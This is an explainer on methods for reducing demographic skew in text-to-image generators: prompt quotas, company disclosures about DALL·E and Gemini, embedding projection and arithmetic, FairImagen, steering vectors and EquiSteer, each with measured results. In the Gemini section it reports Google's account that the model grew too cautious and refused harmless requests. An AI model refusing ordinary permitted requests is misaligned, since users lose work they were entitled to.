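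The occupation results are harder to interpret because the quotas are for racial labels while the score measures skin tone. Equal numbers of White, Asian, Black and other doctors do not necessarily produce equal numbers of light, medium and dark faces. How close they come depends partly on which groups the language model happened to list. The fallback prompts are a more direct test because their target is defined in skin types. Before correction, images for "a person suspected of a crime" and "a person with a criminal record" skewed toward dark skin. After correction, every skin type came within two percentage points of its 16.7% target.

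Nizam and Davis did not test whether naming a group also changes clothing, setting or expression. They acknowledge that the language model's figures may be wrong and that someone could use the method to exclude a group. In a stress test with a target of 80% Black people, 86% of the faces fell in the dark bin, so the method works just as well for a lopsided target.

### What the operator has to choose

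Someone has to choose which attributes to vary, because two genders, seven racial groups and three age bands already make 42 combinations, far more than one batch of images can hold. When a prompt specifies only one attribute, the others can become more stereotyped. Park and colleagues found that "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. In DALL·E 3 tests by Bonna and colleagues, however, asking for racial balance also brought gender close to even, at 52% men, although nearly everyone pictured had medium brown skin.

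The operator chooses the demographic shares separately, or can leave that choice to the user. Even if a language model looks up the figures, someone still has to pick the country and the categories.

A system that rewrites prompts to diversify its images should leave a prompt unchanged if it already specifies the demographic attribute, such as gender or race, or if it describes a historical group whose makeup is known. In 2024, Google's Gemini failed to make the historical exception and generated racially diverse images of Nazi-era German soldiers.

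### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 on 18 July 2022, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that works "at the system level" when a prompt, such as "firefighter", describes a person without giving race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This is hard to interpret without a starting rate, because it could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

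OpenAI did not explain in the announcement what the technique does. According to NBC News' *No quick fix*, users suspected that the service was secretly adding words for gender or race to their prompts. Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed with access to the model, described the rumoured method as random insertion and found that the updated model followed his prompts less accurately. OpenAI told the reporter that it was working on bias at all levels of the system, but neither confirmed nor denied the rumour. Random insertion would fit the condition OpenAI announced and would explain Woolf's complaint, but it is still an inference that OpenAI used it.

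Google's case is less clear. In early February 2024 the company added image generation to its Gemini app, using its Imagen 2 model. Users soon posted historically inaccurate pictures, and Google paused all image generation of people. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan added that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

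Google has explained what went wrong but not which technique caused it. Michigan Public (2024) reported it as a "fine-tuning" error, which suggests a change to the weights. Raghavan writes only "tuned" and "tuning", which can also refer to changes that leave the weights alone, as when OpenAI writes of "tuning the system prompt". Google may have added words to prompts, changed the instructions given to the language model that writes the prompts, trained the generator, or done several of these. Its account therefore does not establish that Gemini was a failure of prompt rewriting, though people often cite it as one.

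| | What the company has disclosed | What it has not |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2, 2022 | Applies when a prompt about a person gives no race or gender | What the technique changes; the target shares |
| DALL·E 3, 2023 | ChatGPT rewrites prompts, under tuned instructions | The target shares |
| Gemini, 2024 | "Tuning" to show a range of people, without an exception for history | Whether it acted on prompts, instructions or weights |

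### The factuality tax

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a fairness statement reduces historical accuracy. It tests DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, but not Gemini, whose image generation was paused. Its benchmark has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each entry names a historical event, a group of participants, and the races or genders that were present. GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled the groups using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

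The prompt asked for the faces of representative members of the group, with or without a fairness statement like that of Bansal and colleagues. A classifier then listed the races or genders in each picture. The table gives the results for DALL·E 3. "Correct" is the share of all possible races or genders whose presence or absence in the picture matches history. "Surplus" is the number of races or genders shown minus the number historically present, as a share of all possible ones, so 0 is ideal.

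| Prompt | Race: correct | Race: surplus | Gender: correct | Gender: surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 64.9% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| Fairness statement | 56.4% | 31.0% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Statement and "Think step by step" | 62.9% | 23.5% | 71.8% | 22.6% |
| Statement and facts recalled by a language model | 60.9% | 26.3% | 78.1% | 10.4% |
| Statement and facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 14.4% | 79.3% | 0.9% |

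With seven racial groups, a surplus of 31% means that a typical picture shows about two groups too many. Pictures generated without the statement already showed about one too many. Wan, Wu and colleagues call the loss of accuracy added by the statement a factuality tax. A second statement, which asked for people "from diverse" groups, had a similar effect on race. The second statement's gender results are less reliable because the paper gives identical figures for both generators, probably due to a copying mistake.

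Asking a language model to reason step by step before image generation recovered most of the accuracy lost on race but little of that lost on gender. Sometimes the model correctly noted in its reasoning that only men had taken part, but still planned to add women because of the statement requesting diversity.

The proposed remedy is a program that turns the request into search queries and retrieves Wikipedia passages about who took part. A language model condenses the passages into an instruction about the people to show, and the program adds this to the image prompt. With the fairness statement still in place, accuracy then rose above its level without any such statement. This result is for DALL·E 3 only, because Stable Diffusion produced no meaningful pictures from such long prompts.

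The size of the gain is doubtful because the remedy builds its queries the same way the benchmark did to produce its labels, and both draw on the same encyclopedia. Where both rely on the same mistaken passage, the mistake counts as correct. This may partly explain the gap between retrieved and recalled facts on race.

The experiment also adds the statement to every historical prompt, which a careful operator would not do. Checking whether a prompt refers to a historical group before correcting it would avoid much of the loss of factual accuracy. Retrieval is one way to do this, since it can show that a group's gender or racial makeup is a matter of fact even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

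### What the later system cards report

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives detailed figures on demographic representation in 4o image generation, the autoregressive model introduced in ChatGPT in March 2025. It compares the model with DALL·E 3 on prompts such as "a doctor" or "a happy person".

| Pictures of individuals | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
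| Classified as white | 90% | 67% |
| Classified as Black | 0% | 19% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts with more than one gender in 20 attempts | 35% | 46% |
| Expected attributes shown where only one answer fits | 92% | 97% |

The last row shows results on prompts such as "The founding fathers", which test for the kind of mistake Gemini made. So the new model drew a wider range of people and made fewer of these mistakes.

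The row on repeated attempts shows that neither system drew gender evenly for each picture in this test. If a service inserted a gender at even odds each time, all 20 pictures for a prompt would show the same gender about once in 524,000 prompts. This happened with 65% of the prompts on DALL·E 3 and 54% on 4o. The DALL·E 3 result is especially informative because OpenAI called DALL·E 3 through a chat model, where prompt rewriting was meant to add variety. For further improvement, the company planned to add more diverse examples to post-training, which changes the weights.

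The two OpenAI documents also report conflicting results for DALL·E 3. The 2023 card describes a tendency to depict women, while the 2025 addendum reports 86% men. Different prompts may explain this, since the 2023 finding drew on requests from early testers.

Neither of OpenAI's 2026 system cards gives comparable figures for gender, race or skin tone. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that 99.1% of prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures ended safely. It also describes a thinking mode that turns a basic prompt into a researched one, so a language model still fills in what the user left out. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) breaks violations down by category, including hate, violence and sexual content. Violation rates cannot replace demographic figures, because a checker that evaluates one picture at a time will pass each of a hundred pictures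 of male doctors even though the set as a whole is skewed.

### Patch or cure

Smith and colleagues call prompt engineering "a superficial patch rather than a cure". They argue that it leaves the model's associations in place and makes users responsible for fairness. Critics made a similar point about DALL·E 2 to NBC News in 2022, and Woolf thought only retraining could really fix the problem.

Prompting does not remove the model's stereotypes. The blonde civil engineers show that they remain in whatever the prompt leaves open. But a newsroom editor who needs twenty pictures of doctors from a commercial service cannot retrain its model, or choose a less biased one if nobody offers it. For that editor, a quota of prompts that specify demographics achieves most of what a less biased model would. Nizam and Davis measured at most half a second of extra time per new prompt.

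The evidence for general appeals to fairness is much weaker. They had small or erratic effects in 2022 and made two newer generators slightly worse. These results are a poor guide to how well explicit quotas work.

Writing prompts by hand does put a burden on the user. An operator can rewrite prompts instead, but then the service changes requests without the user's knowledge, as DALL·E 2's users suspected. The service can easily fix this by showing the rewritten prompt, which is plain text, next to the picture. The range of images the generator can produce is a harder limit. DALL·E 3 produced no pale skin tones for any wording that Bonna and colleagues tried.

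## Changing the text embedding

The image model receives a prompt only as vectors, so a program can leave the user's words alone and change the vectors after the text encoder produces them. The program can move a vector by any amount, which allows finer adjustments than adding or removing words, and the same calculation can work for prompts that nobody anticipated. The operator needs a pipeline that accepts embeddings as input, which closed services rarely offer.

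Some skew is already measurable in the embedding. In *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a list of occupations and checked whether the embedding of each neutral prompt was closer to that of the "male" or the "female" version. They also generated 100 pictures per occupation. Most occupations leaned male in both the embeddings and the pictures. This doesn't show how much of the skew in the pictures comes from the text, since the image model also learned from skewed data.

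A text embedding often consists of a vector for each token and a pooled vector that summarises the whole prompt. In FLUX.1-dev, T5 produces the token vectors and CLIP produces the pooled vector. Some of the methods below change both kinds of vector and others change only the pooled vector, which affects how well they work.

### Subtracting a direction

Let e be an embedding and u a vector of length one that points from "female" towards "male". The dot product e·u measures how far e extends in that direction. To remove this component, subtract some multiple t of u so that nothing remains along u:

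(e − tu)·u = e·u − t = 0

This gives t = e·u, and the projected embedding is

e′ = e − (e·u)u

Of all vectors with no component along u, e′ is the closest to e. Here is an invented example in two dimensions, with u = (0.6, 0.8):

| Prompt | e | e·u | e′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a male doctor" | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| "a doctor" | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| "a female doctor" | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | (0.8, −0.6) |

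The embedding of the neutral prompt starts one unit from that of the male prompt and three from that of the female prompt. After projection, all three embeddings are identical, so a user who asks for a female doctor no longer reliably gets one. An operator has to skip the projection for such prompts or use a weaker correction.

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, developed a gentler one, now known as debiasVL. They used full projection for image classifiers but dropped it for image generators, where they wanted to balance the gender information instead of eliminating it. Their correction uses pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". If d is the difference between the two embeddings in a pair, and there are n pairs, the new embedding is

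e* = (I + (λ/n) Σ ddᵀ)⁻¹ e

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength. In the example above, d = 4u, so the formula divides the component along u by 1 + 16λ and leaves the rest alone. With λ = 0.25, that component shrinks from 2 to 0.4. As λ grows, the result approaches full projection.

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees Across Modalities and Tasks* (2026) presents a newer method that also needs no training. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the method balanced gender for neutral prompts and made fewer mistakes than earlier methods when the prompt stated a gender.

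### Why the pictures can stay skewed

Chuang and colleagues calculated their matrix from 80 professions and tested it on 20 others, again with Stable Diffusion 2.1. On the new professions, the average distance between the male and female embeddings fell by 70%, from 0.54 to 0.16. The pictures changed much less. Their FD for gender fell from 0.412 to 0.354, roughly from a 79/21 split to 75/25, and their FD for five racial groups fell from 0.528 to 0.455. When people rather than CLIP labelled the pictures, FD for gender fell somewhat more, from 0.472 to 0.372.

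The likely reason is that the image model still has to give a person some appearance when the embedding contains no gender information, and it has learned who usually appears with a stethoscope or a hard hat. Smith and colleagues describe the image model as defaulting to the most probable group. If a model draws 80% men when the text favours neither gender, it will still draw 80% men after a perfect projection.

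A single gender axis is also a simplification. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, calculated separate directions for "male" and "female" in CLIP and found that they were positively correlated, perhaps because both words imply a person. Moving an embedding away from "male" is therefore not the same as moving it towards "female".

### FairImagen: projection plus noise

Fu and colleagues combine a projection with noise that puts some group information back. FairImagen starts from a small set of prompts with known groups, such as "a lady playing computer". From their embeddings it calculates a matrix P whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one, chosen to minimise

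−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

Σ is the covariance of the embeddings, so the first term favours directions in which the prompts differ a lot. Each row of B points towards the average embedding of one group, so the second term penalises directions that reveal the group. During generation, the program replaces the pooled vector and every token vector e with PPᵀe, the part of e that lies along the chosen directions. Fu and colleagues tried keeping between 200 and 2,000 directions. With fewer directions, the pictures were generally more balanced but matched the prompt less well and looked worse.

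The next step adds noise, ε·δ·ν, to the pooled vector. The direction ν points from the average of all the labelled prompts to the average of one group, δ is a random value taken from that group's prompts, and ε sets the strength. Fu and colleagues added the noise because projection alone tended to produce overly neutral people. In their example, a male firefighter has a beard with the noise and a bland, clean-shaven face without it.

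The noise also affected balance. The fairness score is 1 when groups appear in equal shares and 0 when only one group appears. For gender, the score was 0.136 without projection, 0.167 with projection and noise in arbitrary directions, and 0.455 with projection and group-based noise. Much of the improvement therefore depends on adding gender back at random, as one would expect if the image model has its own default gender.

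To correct several attributes at once, FairImagen treats each combination, such as "Asian female", as a group and calculates one projection for all the groups. In a test on gender and race, this single projection scored 0.429 for gender, compared with 0.106 for projecting out the attributes one after the other. The scores for race were similar, at 0.325 and 0.345 respectively.

The main test used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate 12 pictures for each of 100 professions. "Separate prompts" means that each prompt names a demographic group. "Prompt match" is a rescaled CLIP score.

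| Correction | Fairness before | Fairness with FairImagen | Fairness with separate prompts | Prompt match, before and with FairImagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.167 | 0.560 | 0.732 | 0.785, 0.771 |
| Race | 0.193 | 0.389 | 0.444 | 0.785, 0.760 |
| Age | 0.165 | 0.412 | 0.210 | 0.783, 0.742 |
| Gender and race: gender score | 0.163 | 0.537 | 0.690 | 0.785, 0.753 |
| Gender and race: race score | 0.193 | 0.320 | 0.478 | 0.785, 0.753 |

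For gender alone, the scores correspond to a split of about 92/8 before correction and 72/28 after. With only 12 pictures per profession, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.77 on average, so FairImagen is closer to balance than its score of 0.56 suggests. Race remains far from balanced. FairImagen clearly beat separate prompts only on age, which suggests Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't follow stated ages well.

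Scores for how well images matched their prompts fell by 2% to 5%, and a separate score for visual quality fell from 0.574 to about 0.54. Correcting for gender and race together also made backgrounds and styles less consistent.

Fu and colleagues count it as a strength that FairImagen still drew mostly men for "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith", while separate prompts added women. But the method doesn't distinguish historical facts from stereotypes. The images may have stayed mostly male only because the model's association was too strong for the correction, and a strong stereotype about a modern job could persist for the same reason.

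### Adding a signal

An operator can also skip the subtraction and add a group signal to each picture's embedding. Embedding arithmetic is the simplest version. Sambandham and Schön take ten professions, subtract the embedding of "doctor" from that of "female doctor" and so on, and average the ten differences. They scale the result to length one to get an attribute vector v. For each picture, the program draws a group from the target distribution and uses

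e(new) = e + αv

The method's table holds 14 vectors: two for gender, four for race and eight for combinations of the two. On FLUX.1-dev, the method changes only CLIP's pooled vector.

They tested it with α = 1.25 and 100 pictures per profession, and scored balance by entropy, which is 0 if every picture shows the same group and 1 if all groups appear equally often. For firefighters, the combined vectors raised the gender score from 0.50 to 0.99 and the race score from 0.17 to 0.82. The profession remained just as recognisable, according to models that answer questions about images. The paper presents its four test professions as unseen, but mechanic is also one of the ten used to calculate the vectors.

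Nurses were harder to balance, with gender entropy on FLUX.1-dev rising from 0 to only 0.68. Entropy overstates the improvement, since 0.68 means a split of about 82/18. A vector for gender alone reached 0.95, probably because part of a combined vector of the same length goes toward changing race. The strength needed also varies by profession. In a separate test, carpenters switched to women at α ≈ 0.75, but nurses switched to men only at about 1.5. Raising α has limits, because above 3 the people stopped looking like members of the profession.

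Eunji Kim, Siwon Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, add the signal more cautiously. Their direction for "female" is the embedding of that word minus the embedding of an empty text. Text encoders take input of a fixed length, so a short prompt is followed by an end-of-text token and padding. The method adds the direction only to the vectors for the end-of-text token and padding, and leaves those for the prompt's words unchanged. It uses the changed embedding for the first denoising steps, then alternates between it and the original.

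This weak guidance is meant to nudge the initial noise towards what the researchers call minority regions. To look for these regions, they generated pictures of female CEOs, turned them back into noise, and denoised the result with the neutral prompt. Women reappeared more often than usual, and the researchers take this as evidence that the noise that produces pictures of women is clustered. But traces of the original pictures in the noise could produce the same result.

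Weak guidance improved the average gender split for eight professions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from about 90/10 to 66/34, according to the supplement to *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (2025). Prompts that stated a gender still produced it at least 90% of the time. On Stable Diffusion 3, the rarer gender rose from 0% to 26% of CEOs, but only to 3% of technicians and 0.1% of nurses.

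ITI-GEN learns from reference pictures, which helps with attributes that are hard to put into words, such as a particular skin tone. Training compares the average CLIP embeddings of the pictures for two categories and adjusts the learned tokens until the prompts for those categories differ in the same direction as the pictures do. A second loss term keeps each new prompt close in meaning to the original. Training doesn't use the image model. In Fu and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3, ITI-GEN raised the gender score only from 0.167 to 0.270 and lowered visual quality from 0.574 to 0.528.

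Fair Mapping passes the embedding through a small linear network, without adding a group signal. The network is trained with two losses: one keeps each embedding close to its original position, and the other is the standard deviation of the distances from the neutral embedding to the group-specific ones. In the two-dimensional example, those distances are 1 and 3, so the second loss is 1. Moving "a doctor" to the midpoint between the male and female versions would reduce it to 0. At generation time, a detector decides whether a prompt should pass through the network. Equal distances in the embedding don't guarantee equal numbers of pictures, for the same reason that projection doesn't.

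| Method | What the operator must train or calculate | Access needed for generation | Can the operator set the shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| debiasVL | One matrix, from pairs of prompts | Text embedding | No |
| FairImagen | One projection, from labelled prompts | Pooled and token vectors | Only by adjusting the noise and checking the results |
| Embedding arithmetic | Averaged differences between prompts | Pooled vector | Yes, by how often it draws each vector |
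| Weak guidance | One subtraction per attribute | Text embedding, at each denoising step | Partly; the added direction often fails to change the group |
| ITI-GEN | Tokens, from reference pictures | Input to the text encoder | Yes, by how often it uses each token |
| Fair Mapping | A small linear network | Text embedding | No |

Where the answer is yes, the operator controls the signals, and the pictures may still not follow them, as the nurses show.

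### Rephrased prompts and groups of people

Most of these results come from short prompts about one person. The supplement on weak guidance also reports tests on 35 professions with five other wordings, such as "a painting of a CEO" and "a CEO laughing", where the correction almost vanished. The share of women differed from 50% by an average of 32.3 points on unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 31.7 points with weak guidance. Women went from 3% to 6% of CEOs and stayed at 98% of nurses. The guidance method Fair Diffusion reduced the average difference to about 13 points in the same test. The change of professions may explain part of the failure, but an operator can't rely on users to word their prompts like "A photo of a CEO".

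When a prompt asks for several people, a change to the embedding affects all of them, so a vector for "Black male" pushes every nurse in a group the same way. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this with 4,500 pictures per method, using prompts that each asked for two to four people. On FLUX.1-dev, embedding arithmetic reduced the racial skew across all pictures from 0.748 to 0.079, where 0 is balanced. But diversity within each picture fell from 0.524 to 0.285, where 1 is as varied as possible. The pictures also matched their prompts much less well.

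In the same test, FairImagen left FLUX.1-dev almost unchanged, with a racial skew of 0.744. The version tested projected only the pooled vector, whereas Fu and colleagues also project the token vectors, so this was not a full test of the method. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the same version reduced racial skew from 0.615 to 0.385.

To vary the people within a picture, Sambandham and Schön locate each person early in denoising and apply a different attribute vector in each person's region. On FLUX.1-dev, diversity within pictures rose to 0.794 and racial skew fell to 0.299. Generating a picture of three people took 14.6 seconds instead of 7.8. The method also requires a trained network to find the people, and it does not account for attributes specified in the prompt, so "four male doctors" may include women.

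## Adding attribute directions to activations

A program can also change the denoising network's activations during image generation, instead of changing the text embedding. The usual tool is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes an attribute more likely when added to the activations. The simplest way to make one is to compare activations from two prompts. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations for "a photo of a Black man" and "a photo of a man", subtracted the second from the first, and used the difference to steer new pictures. Zaleska and colleagues instead take their directions from a classifier trained on activations.

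Embedding arithmetic does the same subtraction on text embeddings, but changing an embedding may have little effect on the image, as happened with nurses. A steering vector can act at every layer and denoising step, with a separate strength for each. The program can also check the activations first to see whether the prompt has already determined the attribute.

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, but its effect is similar to that of a rank-one LoRA, the smallest kind. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a weight update of the form baᵀ adds the direction b to a layer's output, multiplied by aᵀz, where z is the layer's input. The amount added therefore varies with the input, whereas a plain steering vector adds the same amount every time.

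### Learned directions in the U-Net bottleneck

Hang Li, Chengzhi Shen and colleagues (2024) added one learned vector per attribute at the U-Net bottleneck. To learn a vector c for "female", their method generates pictures from prompts that contain the word, adds noise to them, and gives the frozen network the same prompts without the word. Training adjusts c to minimise the average of

‖ε − ε(noisy picture, t, prompt without "female", c)‖²

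The first ε is the noise that was added, and the second is the network's prediction of it. The prompt no longer mentions a woman, so c has to supply that information. During generation, the program adds c to the bottleneck activation h.

Adding attribute directions reduces skew considerably. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 36 occupations, and the average gender split improved from about 85/15 to 63/37. But a fixed vector also affects prompts that already state a gender. When Gaintseva and colleagues prompted a steered model for a man, only 65% of the pictures showed one, compared with 99% from the unmodified model.

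The method also depends on the U-Net's bottleneck, which newer transformers lack. Sambandham and Schön adapted it to FLUX.1-dev by adding the learned vector to a single transformer block, but racial skew rose slightly, from 0.748 to 0.797.

### How EquiSteer builds its vectors

Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, moved steering to the cross-attention layers and replaced training with averages. They wanted to erase unwanted content such as nudity. EquiSteer, published in July 2026 by an overlapping team, uses the same kind of vector to correct demographic skew. For gender, the steps are:

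1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute. Nine pairs of subjects, such as "a boy" and "a girl", in 14 contexts, such as "on a beach" or "with kittens", make 126 pairs.
2. Generate pictures from both prompts in each pair, and record the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step.
3. Average each output over all regions of the picture and over all pairs.
4. Subtract the average for one gender from the average for the other, and scale the difference to length one.

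The same contexts, such as beaches and kittens, appear on both sides of the subtraction, so they should mostly cancel out. The result is one vector per layer, step and attribute, so a model with 16 cross-attention layers and 50 steps would need 800 vectors for "female" alone. For race and age, the researchers compare prompts that state the attribute with prompts that leave it out, using 210 pairs for each value.

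The dot product of an attribute's vector with the activation at an image region indicates how strongly the attribute is present there. In an example from CASteer, the dot product with the vector for the cartoon dog Snoopy was high in the regions that became Snoopy and low everywhere in a picture of an ordinary dog.

### Gate, projection and injection

Here is an invented activation with only three numbers, (2, 0.5, 3). Let the male direction be (1, 0, 0) and the female direction (0, 1, 0), and let the third number stand for everything else, such as a white coat. Suppose the random draw for this picture is "female" and the strength is 1.8. Plain addition gives

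(2, 0.5, 3) + 1.8 · (0, 1, 0) = (2, 2.3, 3)

The activation now carries strong signals for both genders, so the picture may show an ambiguous mixture. Stronger steering would overwhelm the male signal, but it would also override prompts that ask for a man. EquiSteer handles these two problems separately.

It begins with a gate, which determines whether to intervene at all. At the first denoising step, in one chosen layer, the program computes the dot product of every region's activation with each attribute vector, and keeps the largest value for each attribute. It uses the largest because evidence of an attribute may be confined to a small part of the picture. It then compares this value with

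threshold = (average for prompts that state the attribute + average for neutral prompts) / 2

For gender, the researchers calculated both averages from prompts about cleaners and counselors, two occupations they left out of the tests. If the dot product for any attribute exceeds its threshold, the program treats the prompt as attribute-specific and generates the picture without correction. If the thresholds are 3 for male and 1.2 for female, the dot products in the example, 2 and 0.5, are both below them, so the program applies the correction. The program does not check whether the prompt describes a person, so by this rule it also steers a prompt for an empty beach.

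Next comes a projection like the one for text embeddings, now at every cross-attention layer and every step:

c′ = (I − UUᵀ)c

The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that together cover all the attribute vectors. In the example, this removes both gender components and leaves (0, 0, 3). EquiSteer then adds the target vector:

(0, 0, 3) + 1.8 · (0, 1, 0) = (0, 1.8, 3)

The strength is calibrated for each layer and step as the largest dot product, averaged over prompts that state the attribute. The female signal should therefore be about as strong as if the user had asked for a woman. Finally, the program can rescale the activation to its original length, which here gives about (0, 1.87, 3.12).

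The example simplifies EquiSteer, which builds its male and female vectors from the same prompt pairs with the roles swapped, so the two vectors should point in opposite directions. With a female direction of (−1, 0, 0), plain addition would shrink the male component from 2 to 0.2, leaving almost no gender signal. The full procedure would set the male component to −1.8.

### Results and quality costs

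Gaintseva and colleagues tested eight professions, including CEO, technician and nurse, with 1,000 pictures per profession in the main gender test. Their parity gap is the average distance between each group's share and an equal share. The gap fell most for gender on Stable Diffusion 1.5, dropping 87% from 0.403 to 0.051, or from about a 90/10 split to 55/45. Women's share of technician pictures rose from 0.7% to 37.5%, and men's share of nurse pictures rose from 0.7% to 43.2%.

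The other results are for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and SANA, a newer transformer-based generator. The supplementary tests in the table used 100 pictures per profession.

| Attribute and model | Main test | Supplementary test, CLIP labels | Supplementary test, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, SD-1.5 | 0.403 to 0.051 (−87%) | 0.430 to 0.253 (−41%) | – |
| Gender, SDXL | 0.381 to 0.075 (−80%) | 0.399 to 0.239 (−40%) | 0.415 to 0.243 (−41%) |
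| Gender, SANA | 0.473 to 0.097 (−79%) | 0.474 to 0.146 (−69%) | 0.480 to 0.146 (−70%) |
| Race, SDXL | 0.172 to 0.042 (−76%) | 0.145 to 0.095 (−35%) | 0.243 to 0.085 (−65%) |
| Race, SANA | 0.178 to 0.039 (−78%) | 0.216 to 0.127 (−41%) | 0.286 to 0.117 (−59%) |
| Age, SDXL | 0.276 to 0.115 (−58%) | 0.274 to 0.160 (−41%) | 0.263 to 0.074 (−72%) |
| Age, SANA | 0.387 to 0.060 (−85%) | 0.382 to 0.093 (−76%) | 0.394 to 0.103 (−74%) |

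The paper also covers Stable Diffusion 2.1, but gives no parity gap for neutral prompts on that model. A reduction of 40% to 80% is a fairer summary than 87%. The smaller samples can't explain the weaker supplementary results, since with 100 pictures per profession a perfectly balanced generator would show a gender gap of only about 0.04 by chance.

For race, the GPT-4o labels are more credible. If they are correct, CLIP recognised only 26% of the white people in SDXL's pictures and 5% in SANA's. Two human annotators also labelled small samples. In their SANA samples, the share of white people fell from 66% to 15%, where equal shares would be 20%. The gender result was worse, with women in only 24% of 50 corrected SANA pictures. If each picture had been equally likely to show a woman or a man, a share that low would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such samples.

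The ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 adds one component at a time:

| Version | Gender gap, neutral prompts | Women when requested (at most) | Men when requested (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection only | 0.165 | 98% | 88% |
| Injection and projection | 0.095 | 89% | 73% |
| Injection, projection and gate | 0.051 | 99% | 99% |

Projection brings neutral prompts closer to balance, but it also removes a gender the user asked for. The gate fixes this. However, the drop from 0.095 to 0.051 in the last row is odd, because a gate can only withhold the correction, which shouldn't normally improve balance on neutral prompts.

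In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, doubling the thresholds let more prompts through the gate and, as expected, reduced the gap, from 0.253 to 0.113. That is close to the 0.095 measured without a gate, and it suggests that 0.051 came from an unusually good run. The drop also suggests that the default gate leaves many neutral prompts uncorrected. Strongly stereotyped prompts may be the most likely to go uncorrected, if "a nurse" already produces nearly the same activations as "a female nurse".

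The best threshold differs between models and attributes, so an operator has to recalibrate the gate for each model and attribute. On SDXL, doubling the threshold halved the gender gap, from 0.120 to 0.060, and when a prompt specified a gender, at least 98% of the pictures still showed it. On SANA, doubling the threshold reduced that share to less than 60%. For race on SDXL, raising the threshold did not improve balance and made the model follow stated races less often.

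EquiSteer still works when the prompt's wording changes, unlike weak guidance on the text embedding. With paraphrased prompts, it reduced the gender gap from 0.376 to 0.100 on SDXL and from 0.457 to 0.100 on SANA. It also reduced the gap with longer prompts that described an office or the lighting. The method can correct several attributes in the same image, one after another. When it corrected gender, race, age and body type together, the gender gap was 0.012 on SDXL and 0.009 on SANA, unexpectedly smaller than when it corrected gender alone.

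The measured loss of quality is small. The researchers generated 30,000 images from captions of everyday photographs and computed CLIP-T, here on a scale of 0 to 100, and CMMD, a distance similar to FID but based on CLIP features.

| Model | CLIP-T, before and after | CMMD, before and after (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SD-1.5 | 26.42, 26.63 | 0.532, 0.519 |
| SD-2.1 | 26.55, 26.36 | 0.524, 0.555 |
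| SDXL | 26.51, 26.75 | 0.794, 0.796 |
| SANA | 26.93, 26.77 | 0.890, 0.905 |

These scores describe large sets of pictures. They would not reveal, for example, that the women's pictures have different backgrounds from the men's.

### Unwanted changes to the rest of the picture

In the worked example, projection left the third number, the white coat, unchanged. In a real network, an attribute direction can overlap with features such as clothing or housing, and steering then changes those too. Park, Lee and colleagues call this attribute entanglement. They tested two earlier methods, closed-form edits and the bottleneck vectors, on the prompt "face of successful man with his house". Both produced more Black and Indian men, but they also changed the houses and linked some racial groups with poor or run-down homes, replacing one stereotype with another.

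Adding the same vector everywhere in the image probably contributes to the problem. EquiSteer sets the vector's strength based on the region where the attribute is most pronounced, then adds the vector at that strength to every region, including walls and sky.

The proposed remedy, entanglement-free attention (EFA), lets each region take in a different amount of the attribute. It extends the cross-attention calculation with the words for the target group, such as "a female person":

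output = softmax([QKᵀ/√d, A(z)]) · [V, Vₐ]

QKᵀ/√d gives the usual scores between image regions and prompt words, where d is the length of each query and key. A small trained network takes the image features z and predicts scores A(z) for the added words. As in ordinary cross-attention, the softmax turns the scores into proportions, so each region receives a mixture of the prompt's values V and the added values Vₐ. Ideally, a region showing a face draws much more on Vₐ than a region showing a wall, which should draw almost nothing from it.

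To train the small network, Park, Lee and colleagues generated 2,000 pictures for each gender or race and used a separate program to mark the people in them. For "female", training covers two situations:

- The picture shows a woman and the prompt also says "female". The attribute is already there, so the loss penalises any attention to the added words.
- The picture shows a woman but the prompt says "male". The network has to restore the woman within the marked area, and the loss penalises attention to the added words outside it.

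To generate each picture, the program picks a group at random and applies the matching scores in a few layers. It no longer needs the markings at this stage.

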